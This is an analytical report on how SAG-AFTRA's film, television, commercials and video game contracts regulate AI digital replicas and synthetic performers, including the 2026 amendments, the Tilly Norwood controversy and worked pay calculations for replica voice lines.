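| Any performer filmed in the front seat of a car | Moving the performer to the back seat in the same scene | None |
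| Schedule F (a flat fee above a set amount) | Any scenes in the same film | None unless negotiated |

Truthdig's *SAG-AFTRA's New Contract Falls Short on AI* (2023) lists the Schedule F exemption among the contract's loopholes and puts the threshold at $80,000 per film. The contract sets no minimum payment for a Schedule F performer's replica, whether the studio uses it in the original film or another one, but the performer must still consent and can use that to negotiate a payment. For other performers, the minimum for use in another film is the day rate, or the rate in the relevant union contract if the replica appears in a different medium.

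Under this rule, a performer may earn less than they would have in person. The producer's estimate leaves out overtime, penalties for late meals or short rest periods, and the idle days between scenes that the contract sometimes requires producers to pay for. An actor with scenes on Monday and Friday might be paid for the whole week in person, but for only two days if a replica were used.

The producer also makes the estimate, which must be in good faith and use "objective criteria," but the contract does not require the performer's agreement. If the producer counted two days instead of four in the low-budget example, the actor would lose $1,668. Hyperallergic's *AI Protections Prove Polarizing Among SAG Members* (2023) reported that the voice actor Sara Cravens objected to relying on producers' good faith. A production schedule would give an arbitrator some basis for checking the estimate,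 but the two sides could still easily dispute how long an unfilmed scene would have taken.

If the replica's scenes remain in the finished work, the performer receives residuals whenever performing those scenes in person would have earned them. Residual formulas based on time and salary count the days and pay for the replica's scenes along with those for the performer's own work.

### Background actors

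Background actors have the same rights as principal performers to notice and separately signed consent. They receive a full day's pay if the producer scans them on a day when they have no other paid work. Unlike principal performers, they receive no further pay when the producer uses the copy as a background figure in the same film.

The contract limits the use of background actors' digital replicas in two ways. First, producers may not use replicas in place of the people needed to reach the "coverage maximums," the number of background jobs on a production that fall under the union contract. Second, a producer may not use a background actor's replica "to circumvent the engagement of that background actor." SAG-AFTRA told members that a producer who would have hired a background actor for a week cannot hire that person for a day and use the replica for the rest.

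At the 2026 minimum of $231 a day, a week's work pays $1,155. A producer who hired someone for one day and used a scan for the other four would save $924 per person, before benefit contributions. To prove a breach, the union would have to show that the producer would otherwise have hired that person for those four days, which may be hard because people often book this work one day at a time. Once a producer has hired enough people to reach the coverage number, it can add digital figures to fill a stadium. The replica rules also exclude "tiling," in which a crew films the same crowd in different positions and joins the shots.

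If the company uses a background actor's digital copy in a principal role, the actor's pay rises to at least the minimum for a principal performer for each estimated day of work, plus any residuals due. Pay also rises to a day performer's rate if the company alters a background actor's mouth to deliver a line of dialogue. To use the copy in a different film, the company must obtain new consent and bargain for at least the background day rate. It may not ask for this consent when it hires the actor, even for a trilogy.

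### The 2026 amendments

SAG-AFTRA and the studios kept this structure when they renewed the contracts in 2026 and added several specific protections. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists many of them beside the rules they changed. In TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, Crabtree-Ireland described them as "a lot of small pieces and mid-sized pieces" that together made a fundamental improvement.

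The first change concerns replicas made without a scan. By 2026 a company could build a copy from footage it had already shot for the film. The 2023 definition of an employment-based replica required the performer's "physical participation," so a studio could have argued that an actor who was never scanned had not taken part in making one. The copy would not clearly have counted as independently created either, because the studio had hired the actor for the role. The new contract treats these copies as employment-based, with the same requirements for consent and pay, including for background actors.

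The parties also narrowed the meaning of "scripted." Under the 2023 wording, a producer could rewrite a scene after filming it, alter the actor's performance to fit and claim that the result was "as scripted." Now a script counts only if the performer had received it by the last day of work on that scene. But the change does not clearly help an actor who left out a line from the script he was given.

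The rule on dubbing is probably the largest reversal. In 2024 the union defended exempting dubbing from the consent requirement as a continuation of standard practice, since its contracts already allowed dubbing. But conventional dubbing uses another person's voice, while a replica can make the original actor appear to speak fluent Korean. For films and programs that begin principal photography on or after July 1, 2027, producers must obtain consent before using a replica to dub a performance into another language. Productions that began shooting earlier remain under the old rule for as long as they are in circulation.

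The 2023 contract required consent, bargaining and benefit contributions for independently created replicas of performers, but set no minimum fee. The 2026 contract sets the minimum at the day performer rate and adds residuals on the same basis as for a human performance. Famous actors would probably have demanded much more anyway, so the change should matter most to lesser-known performers and perhaps to the families of performers who have died.

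SAG-AFTRA acknowledged in July 2024 that, under the 2023 terms, a producer could keep using a replica during a strike if the performer had consented beforehand and the use stayed within that consent. The union said this would not weaken a strike, but it meant that a studio could have finished some scenes while the actors were on strike. Under the new rule, producers may not use a replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work. Routine editing can continue. The rule may be hard to enforce because the union cannot count on arbitration during a strike.

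The 2023 contract did not cover storage of the files, and the union told members to look to state privacy laws. Producers must now restrict access to people with a legitimate business need and make "commercially reasonable efforts" to prevent unauthorized use or copying. The new terms also bar producers from using fingerprints, palm prints or iris scans for purposes unrelated to the film, except where security equipment requires them.

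The union had maintained that any company buying a replica would also take on the duty to obtain consent, but it admitted that bankruptcy law might create exceptions. The 2026 contract keeps the original producer responsible after a transfer unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer agrees in writing to follow the replica rules and accept arbitration. The union has 21 days to answer and may not withhold approval unreasonably. Keeping the producer responsible gives performers a company to pursue if the buyer ignores the contract, although a claim against a bankrupt producer might be worth little.

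The contract also prohibits producers from using a child's replica to show the child nude or in simulated sexual activity. The ban is outright, so parental consent would not permit such use.

*AI and the Creative Industries* (2026), a note from the British law firm Wiggin, lists the terms on replicas made without a scan, dubbing and security as part of the ratified agreement. It reports that Equity, the British performers' union, responded that it would accept nothing less than "the global industry standard on AI protections." Equity was stating a bargaining position, and its members do not gain these rights from the American contract.

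### Whether a performer can refuse

A producer may decline to hire someone who refuses a scan, as SAG-AFTRA told members in a March 2024 bulletin. The union argued that producers had always been free to reject people for any lawful reason and had already been making scans a condition of employment, but "were less open about it." Under the new contract, a performer at least learns about the scan in time to decide whether to take the job.

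A major complaint during the ratification vote was that performers asked for consent when they were hired might not feel free to refuse. Shaan Sharma, a member of the union's national board who voted against the deal, called this coercion and told the Los Angeles Times (*SAG-AFTRA leaders defend AI protections*, 2023) that "consent at the time of employment isn't consent." Puck's *A Quick Fix for Some of the Actors' AI Contract Fears*, whose writer spent a weekend on video calls with 200 stunt people and 30 voice actors, reported that many were deeply frustrated and that a key concern was the "effectively involuntary" nature of consent. The actor and director Satu Runa told Truthdig that young or desperate actors would feel pressure to "just check the box."

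Cravens asked why the contract did not specify that "consent CANNOT be a condition of employment." The union's point about producers' general freedom to hire does not fully answer her question. The contract prevents producers from seeking consent for most other films when they hire an actor, so the parties were able to write such a limit, but they did not extend it to the film the actor is being hired for.

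The studios had a practical reason to resist such a limit. If a scene depends on a digital copy, a producer needs to know before filming that the actor will allow one. A ban would also have been hard to enforce, because actors often lose roles without hearing why, and few could prove that refusing a scan was the reason. It might still have discouraged producers from putting the demand in writing, and the union could have cited it against those who did.

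The right to refuse protects actors less when the producer can easily replace them. A studio that has built a film around a particular star will probably change the scan clause before it loses the star. An actor up for a two-line part has far less power, and the pay rule may protect that actor better than the consent rule does. If four days of replica scenes cost at least as much in wages as four days of acting, the producer has less reason to demand a copy. Background actors are in the weakest position because they are easy to replace and the producer owes them nothing extra for using the copy in the crowd of the same film.

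In 2026 the union also won a requirement that a producer have an "articulable business reason" when it asks for consent to scan a performer or background actor. This should make it harder to scan a whole cast in case the files prove useful later. But the producer does not have to volunteer its reason during hiring, and a performer who wants the job may hesitate to ask. The standard also looks easy to meet, since a planned visual effect or a dangerous scene would presumably be enough.

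The union's leaders defended the 2023 terms mainly as the most they could get. Crabtree-Ireland said that no length of strike would have stopped AI and that staying out longer would not have increased the union's leverage, though nobody can test that claim. Fran Drescher, then the union's president, argued that it was better to get some language into the contract and return for more, because without it "there's nowhere to start to build." The renewal supports her on several points, because its rules on dubbing, scripts and no-scan replicas all amend wording from 2023. On hiring, however, the union gained only the business-reason requirement, and a producer can still turn away an actor who refuses to be copied. Crabtree-Ireland said in 2026 that members felt more secure than they had three years earlier but still had "a very, very strong concern about AI," according to The News International's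 *Hollywood studios and actors union find common ground on AI*.

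## AI-generated performers based on no real person

Software can generate a character whose face, body and voice resemble nobody in particular, and a studio could give that character a part it would once have given to an actor. A right to refuse doesn't protect actors in this case, because there is no identifiable person whose consent the studio needs, or who could negotiate a fee or collect residuals. The software may have learned from thousands of performances, but none of those performers can identify the character as a copy of themselves. An actor would lose the job, and the union's health and pension funds would lose the contributions that come with it. SAG-AFTRA therefore had to negotiate over these characters on behalf of performers in general.

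### The 2023 rules

The 2023 TV/Theatrical contracts call such a character a "Synthetic Performer." Under the SAG-AFTRA memorandum, a digitally created asset has to meet four conditions:

- The producer intends it to create, and it does create, the clear impression of a human performer who is not recognizable as any identifiable person.
- No human voices it.
- It is not a digital replica.
- The producer has no employment arrangement with a human performer for that role in the film.

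A studio that generates a woman's face and body but hires an actor to speak her lines has not used a synthetic performer under this definition. The actor earns a wage, but might work a day or two in a recording booth instead of two weeks on set.

If a producer uses a synthetic performer in a human role, in place of someone it would have hired under the contract, it must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain in good faith over "appropriate consideration, if any." The words "if any" allow the bargaining to end with no compensation. The clause sets no minimum payment or timetable, and a producer could bargain with the union and then use the synthetic performer without its agreement.

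The duty also depends on what the producer would have done without AI. A company making a film entirely with AI might argue that it could never have afforded a cast, so the software replaced nobody. The union would have to show that the company would have hired someone.

Non-human characters are exempt because studios have customarily generated them without hiring performers. The exemption clearly covers a dragon, but an android with an ordinary human face is harder to classify, since viewers would see a person even though the role may not be a "human role."

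Producers do need a real performer's consent if they name the performer and one of the performer's facial features in a prompt, intending to create a synthetic performer with recognizable eyes, nose, mouth or ears, and the result has that feature. They must also bargain with the performer over the use. If the result combines one performer's eyes with another's mouth, the producer needs consent from both. The First Amendment exceptions for independently created replicas also apply, and a producer who bargains with the performer does not have to hold further discussions with the union or make further payments to it.

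This rule is narrow. It would seem not to cover a producer who uploaded a photograph without naming the person, or one who typed a star's name but no facial feature. If the resulting face were recognizable as a whole, the replica rules should apply instead. But a character could draw heavily on one actor's manner and expressions without reproducing any of that actor's facial features.

The union can take violations to arbitration, but the only remedy is money, so a studio that ignored the clause could still finish and release the film. The obvious measure of damages would be the wage a human performer would have earned. In that case, the studio would risk little more than the cost of hiring one.

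### Tilly Norwood

In July 2025 a short video introduced Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated young woman whose makers presented her as an actress, according to Sobhanian's *Tilly Norwood*. Eline Van der Velden, an actor and comedian who also works in technology, created the character through her company Xicoia. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘AI actor’ Tilly Norwood stirs outrage in Hollywood* (2025) reported a search for a Hollywood agent to represent the character.

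The search for an agent drew far more attention than the video had. Van der Velden presented the character at the Zurich Summit, an industry conference, and said she would announce an agency within a few months. The A.V. Club's *SAG-AFTRA says AI "actor" Tilly Norwood is nothing of the sort* described the debut as little more than a publicity stunt. Michigan Public (2025) noted that the character's social media clips had so far shown only monologues to the camera, so it was unclear whether the software could produce a scene with other actors. Van der Velden predicted "stars who never tire, never age," and Comics Beat reported that Xicoia planned more than 40 digital personalities.

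SAG-AFTRA responded on September 30 that Norwood was not an actor but a computer-generated character, made by a program trained on the work of countless professionals. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Refutes the Idea of 'AI Actors' Like Tilly Norwood* reported that the union accused the makers of "using stolen performances to put actors out of work." Fortune (2025) reported that Van der Velden hoped people would welcome AI "as part of the wider artistic family," alongside theatre and painting.

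The union also reminded producers that using a synthetic performer required notice and bargaining, which was nearly all it could demand. A signatory that cast Norwood would have had to do both, but the bargaining might have led to no payment. A company that had not signed the contract had neither obligation and could post clips freely.

Before the 2026 negotiations, a proposal for a stronger rule became known as the "Tilly tax." It would require a production that used a synthetic performer to pay into a fund what it would have paid a union member for the role. Fortune (2026) described the aim as making synthetic performers cost as much as real ones. Brendan Bradley, a member of the union's AI task force, called the idea "the best bad idea we've got in 2026," according to theGeek's *The “Tilly Tax” Is SAG-AFTRA’s Next Move Against AI Actors*.

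### A price in commercials

Advertisers had already agreed to a payment of this kind in the deal they reached with the union on April 11, 2025, three months before Norwood's first video. Under the memorandum that SAG-AFTRA (2025) signed with the Joint Policy Committee, a producer may use a synthetic performer beside at least one human principal on camera if it pays 1.5 times the session fee, the basic payment for performing in a commercial, plus benefit contributions. The producer must pay within 30 days of the first broadcast.

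The on-camera session fee is $855.20, according to a rate sheet from XR, an advertising services company. That rate applies from April 1, 2026, to March 31, 2027, which *JPC Bulletin Regarding Year 2 Commercials Contracts Rate Sheets* (Marcus, 2026) gives as the period for the contract's second-year rates. One and a half fees come to $1,282.80. Companies that authorized the JPC to bargain for them contribute another 19.95% ($255.92), for a total of $1,538.72. Other signatories contribute 23.5% ($301.46), for a total of $1,584.26.

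No performer receives this money, which goes to the benefit funds, according to SAG-AFTRA's (2025) summary for members. A human's session fee with contributions would cost a JPC company $1,025.81, so at this stage the synthetic performer costs one and a half times as much.

Most of a performer's income from a successful commercial, however, comes from use fees, which the advertiser pays for each period in which the commercial runs. Holding fees keep the commercial available between runs. The memorandum mentions both in the synthetic performer clause, but the clause is grammatically ambiguous. It could mean that the producer owes the funds the full use and holding fees that a human would have earned, or only the contributions on those fees. The summary for members has the same ambiguity, and *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts MOAs transform in the digital age* (2025), by DLA Piper, the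 law firm that negotiated for the advertisers, does not resolve it.

The difference is large. The table assumes a JPC company that runs a commercial on streaming platforms for a year, for which the use fee is $10,000. It leaves out holding fees and any credit of one payment against another.

| Performer in the role | Session payment | Use fee | Contributions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human principal | $855.20 | $10,000 | $2,165.61 | $13,020.81 |
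| Synthetic, if the full use fee is due | $1,282.80 | $10,000 | $255.92 | $11,538.72 |
| Synthetic, if only contributions on the use fee are due | $1,282.80 | None | $2,250.92 | $3,533.72 |

An advertiser that owes the full use fee saves little on pay by using a synthetic performer. If it owes only the contributions, a synthetic performer costs little more than a quarter of what a human does. In that case, the clause would deter advertisers mainly from using synthetic performers in commercials with short runs, and they would save the most on the most widely shown commercials.

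The contract also bars producers from using a synthetic performer "primarily or materially for reasons of economy." A producer that does so must pay the funds everything a human would have earned, including use and holding fees. This suggests that the ordinary payment is smaller, because otherwise the penalty would add almost nothing. However, an arbitrator might make the producer pay both the ordinary payment and the penalty. Either way, the union would have to prove that cost was a material reason, which would be difficult because an advertiser can nearly always give a creative reason.

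The fixed price does not apply to a commercial with an entirely synthetic cast. Instead, the producer and the union must bargain over the contribution, "if any," as under the 2023 film contract. An advertiser that replaces its last human actor therefore no longer owes a set payment and might owe nothing. The union may negotiate a high price, but its payment is least certain for these commercials, which employ no human actors.

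The rule on prompts is broader than the one for film. It covers a performer's name, image, photograph or recording and doesn't require a recognizable feature in the result. The producer must get the performer's consent and pay at least one session fee, but then owes no further payment under the section on generative AI. On that wording, a producer with a willing performer could pay $855.20 to use a photograph in a prompt and avoid the larger payment to the funds. The performer could ask for more, though someone short of work might accept the minimum.

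### Why the studios refused to pay

Negotiations over the film and television contracts began on February 9, 2026, and broke off on March 15. During the break, Crabtree-Ireland told a labor summit that the union still wanted to limit both replicas and synthetic performers. Negotiations resumed on April 27 and ended in a deal on May 2, according to AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026). The deal did not include the Tilly tax.

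Two studio sources told TheWrap that the payment was a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. The companies have long resisted contract terms for technology they do not yet use regularly. Their caution has some basis, since nobody knows what a generated character will cost to make or which roles it could fill, and a rate set in 2026 would bind the studios until 2030.

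That explanation is incomplete. A required payment would cost the studios nothing if they never used synthetic performers, and the terms they accepted instead also regulate a hypothetical use. The studios may have cared more about the precedent. Once a contract requires payment for a synthetic performer, the union can ask for a higher rate at every renewal, as it does with wages. Advertisers accepted that risk, but they make short commercials with small casts, while a studio might one day want synthetic characters throughout a series.

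### The test in film and television

The 2026 contract renames these characters "Synthetics," dropping the word "performer," and keeps the duty to notify and bargain. According to the Association of Talent Agents, the producers also agreed to a principle strongly favoring human performances and to a strict schedule for notice and bargaining. They stated that they "do not intend" to use a synthetic in a human role that a human would otherwise perform, unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film or program. If a producer breaks any of these commitments, the union can seek damages that may exceed what a human would have earned.

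The test is hard to meet largely because a digital replica can count as human performance for this purpose, so the producer must show that the synthetic adds significant value over a replica as well. If a scene requires a character to fall through a burning building, the danger would justify not filming an actor there, but it would not justify using a synthetic instead of a replica of an actor who had consented and would be paid. Comparing synthetics with replicas, Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that there was "very little distinction between the two in terms of capabilities." If he is right, few producers will find something that only a synthetic can do.

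He acknowledged that a producer might want to use a synthetic performer when the character is itself artificial. Xicoia's plans suggest another case. If a generated celebrity attracted millions of followers, a studio could argue that no copy of a human actor would bring the same audience. The test may therefore be strictest for minor roles, which any competent performer could play, and weakest for synthetic stars with large followings. That would protect many working actors, but only while such stars remained rare.

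Insiders told TheWrap that the key phrase has no agreed definition. The talent agents' summary does not specify whether saving money counts as value. The commercials contract expressly treats saving money as an improper reason, but a film producer could argue that a cheaper cast paid for better effects and so improved the film. The union could reply that the synthetic performer itself must add the value, which fits the wording better, but an arbitrator would have to decide.

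Saying that studios "do not intend" to do something is weaker than promising that they won't. TheWrap's analysis describes the studios as agreeing that they "will not" use synthetics without the added value, but the talent agents' summary refers only to their intentions. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* also refers only to intentions, and places the statement in a memorandum of understanding. A studio could sign in good faith in 2026 and change its plans in 2028. The union's best answer is the provision on damages, which would make little sense if a producer could not break the commitment.

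TheWrap also reported that the studios had agreed to continue to "overwhelmingly" use union performers. The talent agents' summary does not use that word and describes an agreement that human performers "will continue to perform services" under the contracts. A studio could meet the literal terms of that sentence with a much smaller cast. Even "overwhelmingly" would not give an arbitrator a percentage to apply. Screen Global Production's *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers* (2026) quotes the union's account, which emphasizes the principle favoring human performances and the test of added value.

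### Whether delay and risk will deter studios

Union leaders expect the process to discourage studios. Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that arguing over a synthetic would take roughly a month, which a producer would have to fit around shooting dates, locations and cast availability. He said the studios' uncertainty about AI "is itself a deterrent," because an arbitrator might reject their claim of added value. He expected the terms to keep synthetics "the exception in our industry instead of the rule," according to the film technology site RedShark News. Critics inside the union replied that the standard was too vague to hold up and that the studios would test it.

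A month's delay should matter most to a television series that has to finish an episode every week or two. It would matter less to a film planned a year ahead, since the producer could notify the union early and keep preparing the rest of the production. If the talks fail, the producer can still use the synthetic performer and defend the decision in arbitration.

How much the threat of damages deters a studio depends on how likely the studio is to lose and how much it would have to pay. Suppose a synthetic performer saves a studio $20,000 in wages and contributions, and the studio sees a one-in-four chance that the union will discover a violation and win. If damages equal the lost pay, the expected cost is $5,000, and breaking the rule is profitable. Damages would have to exceed $80,000 for the expected cost to be greater than the saving. This leaves out legal fees, bad publicity and the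 cost of making the character, which would all discourage the studio further. But it shows why the union gained from removing the limit on damages, since under the old measure a studio that expected to win even some of its cases could save money by breaking the rule.

The new wording permits larger awards but doesn't require them. An arbitrator who found a violation could still choose to award only the missing wage, and the contract sets no minimum award or multiple of that wage. Nothing in the talent agents' summary indicates that the union could stop a film's release.

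If studios owed a human's wage for every synthetic performer, whatever their reasons for using one, the union would not have to win an argument about artistic value. The payment would remove the saving on wages but leave others, since a generated character needs no travel, costume fittings or rest between shooting days. A studio that valued those savings could pay and replace as many actors as it liked. The 2026 test could stop some of those uses, because a producer cannot meet it simply by spending money. But it could also allow a cheap, ordinary use if an arbitrator accepts a weak justification.

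A contract can combine the two approaches. The commercials contract already has both a price and a rule about motive, and a film contract could charge for every synthetic while also requiring a good reason to use one. Ivy Kagen Bierman, a lawyer who heads the entertainment practice at Loeb & Loeb, told TheWrap that bargaining over real projects could lay the groundwork for more concrete terms in the next contract. Until then, much will depend on the first arbitration. A strict ruling could make studios reluctant to use synthetics. A lenient one would show every other producer what justification is enough, removing much of the uncertainty that the union is counting on.

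## Voice work in games, animation and advertising

The film and television contracts price a digital replica by estimating how many days the performer would have spent on set. This method suits scenes with a shooting schedule but works badly for voices. Once a company has a software model of an actor's voice, it can produce thousands of new lines without another recording session. The model can also generate replies to a player during the game, so nobody writes the lines in advance or knows how many there will be. SAG-AFTRA told members in March 2025 that a character with such a voice could say "100 lines or a million lines."

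Games have long responded to players by stitching together words and phrases that actors recorded. A generated voice produces the words and phrases too, and no actor could do that for every player at once. There is no comparable in-person job, so the union and the game companies had to invent a price.

### Voice jobs under the 2023 contracts

The replica rules in the 2023 TV/Theatrical contracts apply to voices as well as faces, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Principal Performer Basics* (2024). Those contracts do not cover video games, commercials or television animation, where voice actors find much of their work. Animation got its first AI terms in a separate contract in 2024. The advertisers agreed to theirs in April 2025, in what the Joint Policy Committee (2025) called the first major SAG-AFTRA deal since 2022 reached without a strike. The game companies settled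 two months later, after a 320-day strike.

### The video game strike

The games contract, the Interactive Media Agreement, was due to expire on November 7, 2022. SAG-AFTRA and the large game companies extended it day by day while they negotiated, but a year of bargaining produced no new contract. The union ended the extension on September 25, 2023, according to an interim agreement it later offered to individual producers, and called a strike on July 26, 2024. Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement* (2025) reported that members could not act, sing or authorize the use of their voices for companies under the contract. They could still work for studios that accepted the union's AI terms in an interim agreement.

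By March 2025, SAG-AFTRA and the game companies agreed on many of the terms. A company would need consent to use a replica, describe the intended use and pay for recorded dialogue by the line. They disagreed about which voices these rules protected, how long consent lasted and how much to pay for live speech. The companies also wanted the option to pay ten times scale for the right to use a replica for any purpose the performer agreed to. SAG-AFTRA called that a non-starter because it could conflict with new state laws and undermine the union's other contracts.

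SAG-AFTRA's *Last, Best, and Final A.I. Proposal* (2025) reproduces the companies' offer of May 9. The table compares each side's position in March with the outcome, as described in that offer and published accounts of the settlement.

| Issue | Union, March 2025 | Companies, March 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older recordings | Protected whenever the actor made them | Not protected | Protected if made under the games contract |
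| Linking a voice to an actor | Contracts and business records are enough | The voice must be "objectively identifiable" | "Objectively identifiable" |
| Minimum pay for live speech | Five times scale per year | Five times scale, once | Seven and a half times scale |
| Consent to live speech | Expires after five years | No expiry | No expiry |
| Strikes | All consent to new material stops | Consent stops only for struck games; live speech continues | Consent stops for struck games; performers may suspend it for others; live speech already in a game continues |
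| Reporting | Details of use after release, and a yearly count of live lines | Reasonable efforts to answer requests | A report within 90 days of release |
| Generated characters based on nobody | A list for the union | No list | No list |

By May 2, when SAG-AFTRA published its *Comparison of Union and Employer Proposals as of May 2, 2025* (2025), the companies had changed their position on older recordings. The union had given up yearly payments for live speech, accepting that a company might find it too difficult and expensive to switch the feature off.

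One of the remaining disputes between the union and the companies was over a buyout that would have given a company three years of unlimited dialogue from a performer's replica for six times scale. Companies could have chosen which performers to offer it to. Most performers work fewer than about seven sessions on a game, so six sessions' pay sounds generous, but the union pointed out that a company needing four sessions' worth of lines would pay for four, while one needing forty would offer the buyout and pay for six. Leading actors would have lost the most. The companies seem to have withdrawn the buyout in their final offer.

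They reached a tentative deal on June 9, and the union suspended the strike two days later. Members approved the deal in July by 95.04% to 4.96%, according to TRT World. The companies made several of these concessions during the strike, which suggests the strike helped. The union also made large concessions, since it did not get an expiry date for consent to live speech or the broader test for linking a voice to an actor.

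### What counts as a replica in a game

Under the wording of the final offer, a vocal digital replica has to meet three conditions:

- The company creates it mainly from the actor's work under the games contract.
- It generates new vocal performances that the actor never recorded, in place of the actor.
- Listeners can objectively identify those performances as that actor's, including when the actor is playing a character.

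The condition that a copied voice be "objectively identifiable" as the actor's is a problem for people whose job is to sound like someone else. An actor might use her own voice for a detective, a rasp for a witch and a shriek for a goblin, and a copy of the goblin may not be identifiable as her. The union had wanted to rely on the employment contract, which would show who played the goblin. The agreement does not define "objectively identifiable," according to Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA’s New Video Game Agreement* (2025), so the parties may have to argue over individual voices. On the law firm's reading, the contract exempts a voice that is not identifiable, even if the company made it from an actor's recordings.

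Blending voices creates a similar gap. The union said the companies had confirmed in bargaining that a replica meant one actor and one character. If a studio mixed three actors' voices to make a fourth, none of the three might have a claim. The union asked for a requirement to tell performers about blending, but the companies left it out of their final offer.

A company may also copy an actor it has not hired for the game. The contract calls the result an independently created digital replica, as the film contracts do, but defines it differently. The company might make the replica from a podcast interview or by typing the actor's name into an AI system. The rule protects only people who have worked under a SAG-AFTRA contract in the previous three years, so an actor who retired five years ago would have to rely on state law. It covers prompts that name the performer but not those that name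 a character. The union objected that a company could type in the name of a character it owned, get the actor's voice and owe nothing.

The final offer would have treated a replica as independently created if its main source was work outside the games contract. Davis+Gilbert describe the ratified agreement as stricter, because even a small amount of material from covered game work can bring a replica under the fuller rules. The two categories carry different pay. Apart from live speech, an independently created replica has no minimum price, and the actor has to negotiate for health and retirement contributions.

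Game companies also record actors' movements, using sensors on a suit. The final offer covers replicas of these performances only in scripted cinematic scenes, the film-like sequences between periods of play. For ordinary gameplay, a company can instead pay 125% of scale per recorded session to reuse the movements in its other games, or 135% if it pays more than 90 days after the session. The union called this a permanent buyout, but one that would at least pay movement performers something if AI displaced them.

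### Consent and strikes

As in the film contracts, a company needs separately signed consent and must give a reasonably specific description of the use. For a game, the description must include whether the replica will generate live speech. The company also has to disclose the genre, whether the role comes from an earlier game, and whether the script contains sexual or violent content, profanity or slurs. Game companies often use code names for their titles, and the union said this made it hard for actors to choose jobs or bargain over them. Companies may omit some of these details when they hire an actor in person, but not when they ask to use a replica.

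According to Slator, the ratified terms also require the company to disclose the size of the role. The union had asked for this so that actors would know whether a fee covered 30 lines or 3,000.

As in film, a company generally may not ask for consent to use the replica in other games when it first hires the performer. There is an exception for a franchise, or series of related games, though the two sides had not agreed on a definition by May. The company has to describe how it will use the replica in the later games and agree on pay for each one. Unlike the film exception for sequels, the one in the final offer did not require the performer to have a job on the later game, so a studio could hire an actor for the first game and use only the replica in the second.

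Companies do not need consent to use a replica for temporary dialogue while they develop another game in a franchise the performer has worked on, but they owe one scale payment for this use. They also do not need to ask the performer about an independently created replica if they get it from another company that the performer has authorized to supply it. The union warned members that a voice they licensed elsewhere could therefore end up in a game without the contract's protections.

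The two sides also argued over the use of replicas during strikes. In May the companies were still proposing that performers repay part of their fee before suspending consent, so an actor who had already spent the money might have had to let a company keep using the replica during a strike. The final offer appears to replace repayment with a rule that the company could finish material it had already paid for. The settlement gave performers the right to suspend consent to new material, about a year before film and television actors won a similar rule.

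There is a large exception for live speech. Slator reports that once a company has built a performer's replica into a game for this purpose, the performer cannot withdraw consent during a strike. A popular online game could therefore keep producing new speech in a striking actor's voice for months. The best argument for the exception is that turning the replica off might disrupt a game people had already bought. But the exception weakens a strike most at the companies that rely most on live speech.

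### Pay for recorded lines

For dialogue that a company generates before releasing a game, the minimum is one scale payment for every 300 lines or part of 300. Under the contract, a line is ten words on average, or one sound such as a monster's growl.

Scale rose by 15.17% on ratification, then by 3% in November 2025 and another 3% in November 2026, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*. The union's bargaining chart used a round figure of $1,000 for scale, which these increases raise to about $1,222.

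If a company uses a replica to generate 9,500 words of dialogue and 50 shouts and grunts, the words count as 950 lines and the sounds as 50. Dividing the total of 1,000 by 300 gives 3.33, which rounds up to four payments, so the actor receives at least $4,888. The company also owes 17.5% in benefit contributions, or $855. The generated lines count as four sessions toward the actor's bonus for working many sessions on one game.

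| Use of the replica | Scale payments | Minimum pay | With contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor character, 10 lines | 1 | $1,222 | $1,436 |
| Supporting character, 1,000 lines | 4 | $4,888 | $5,743 |
| Leading character, 6,000 lines | 20 | $24,440 | $28,717 |
| Live speech, any number of lines | 7.5 | $9,165 | $10,769 |

Counting lines works better than estimating production days, as the film rule does, because a game's dialogue files show how many words the replica spoke. The formula also sets the same minimum pay for ten lines as for three hundred, so a company saves nothing on the union minimum by replicating an actor for a small part.

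The formula is less generous for long roles than it may look. Three hundred lines of ten words come to 3,000 words, or about twenty minutes of speech at an ordinary pace. Software does not need rehearsal or second takes, and the company can generate as many versions as it likes but pays only for the ones it chooses.

For replicas of a performer's appearance in scripted scenes, the company still pays by estimated production days, as in film. If it copies both voice and appearance for the same content, it owes the higher of the two amounts.

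### Pay for live speech

The parties call speech that a replica produces during play "real-time generation." The minimum payment for it is 750% of scale, or $9,165 in the example, and the actor also receives the maximum bonus for multiple sessions. Davis+Gilbert reports that this minimum also applies to independently created replicas, which otherwise have no set price. A well-known example of real-time generation is Darth Vader in *Fortnite*, which uses an AI version of James Earl Jones's voice and led to an unfair labor practice charge against the game's producer.

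A rate per line would have nearly banned live speech. If 100,000 players each heard twenty new lines, the character would speak two million lines, and the formula for recorded dialogue would require 6,667 payments, or more than $8 million. No studio would pay that to an ordinary actor for one character. A flat fee makes live speech affordable, but it also means that the actor's minimum pay does not depend on how much the voice is worth to the game.

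The flat fee becomes cheaper than the line rate after 2,100 lines. At the line rate, seven payments cover exactly 2,100 lines and cost $8,554, and one more line raises the total to $9,776. For a character with 6,000 lines, a company would save $15,275 in minimum pay by generating the speech during play instead of in advance. The union identified this incentive in the buyout, since companies will choose the fixed price when they expect to use more lines than the same money would buy at the line rate. Some protection remains because the performer has to agree specifically to speech generated during play, and writers may not want software to improvise an important scene.

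The union had asked for five times scale each year, because some online games run for a decade or more. Over ten years that would have come to fifty times scale, compared with a minimum of seven and a half under the settlement. Actors with enough bargaining power can still ask for yearly payments. In May the union also proposed that the live-speech rate expire with the contract, so that the companies would have to negotiate a new one when both sides knew more about the technology. The companies left that out of their final offer.

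### The usage report

When a company uses an actor's replica in a game, it must send the actor a report within 90 days of the game's release. The report must describe which characters used the replica and explain how the company calculated the pay, for example by giving the number of lines. Without the report, the actor would lack the rough idea of the amount of work that comes from recording in a studio. Playing the game might not help, since a large one can contain hundreds of hours of material.

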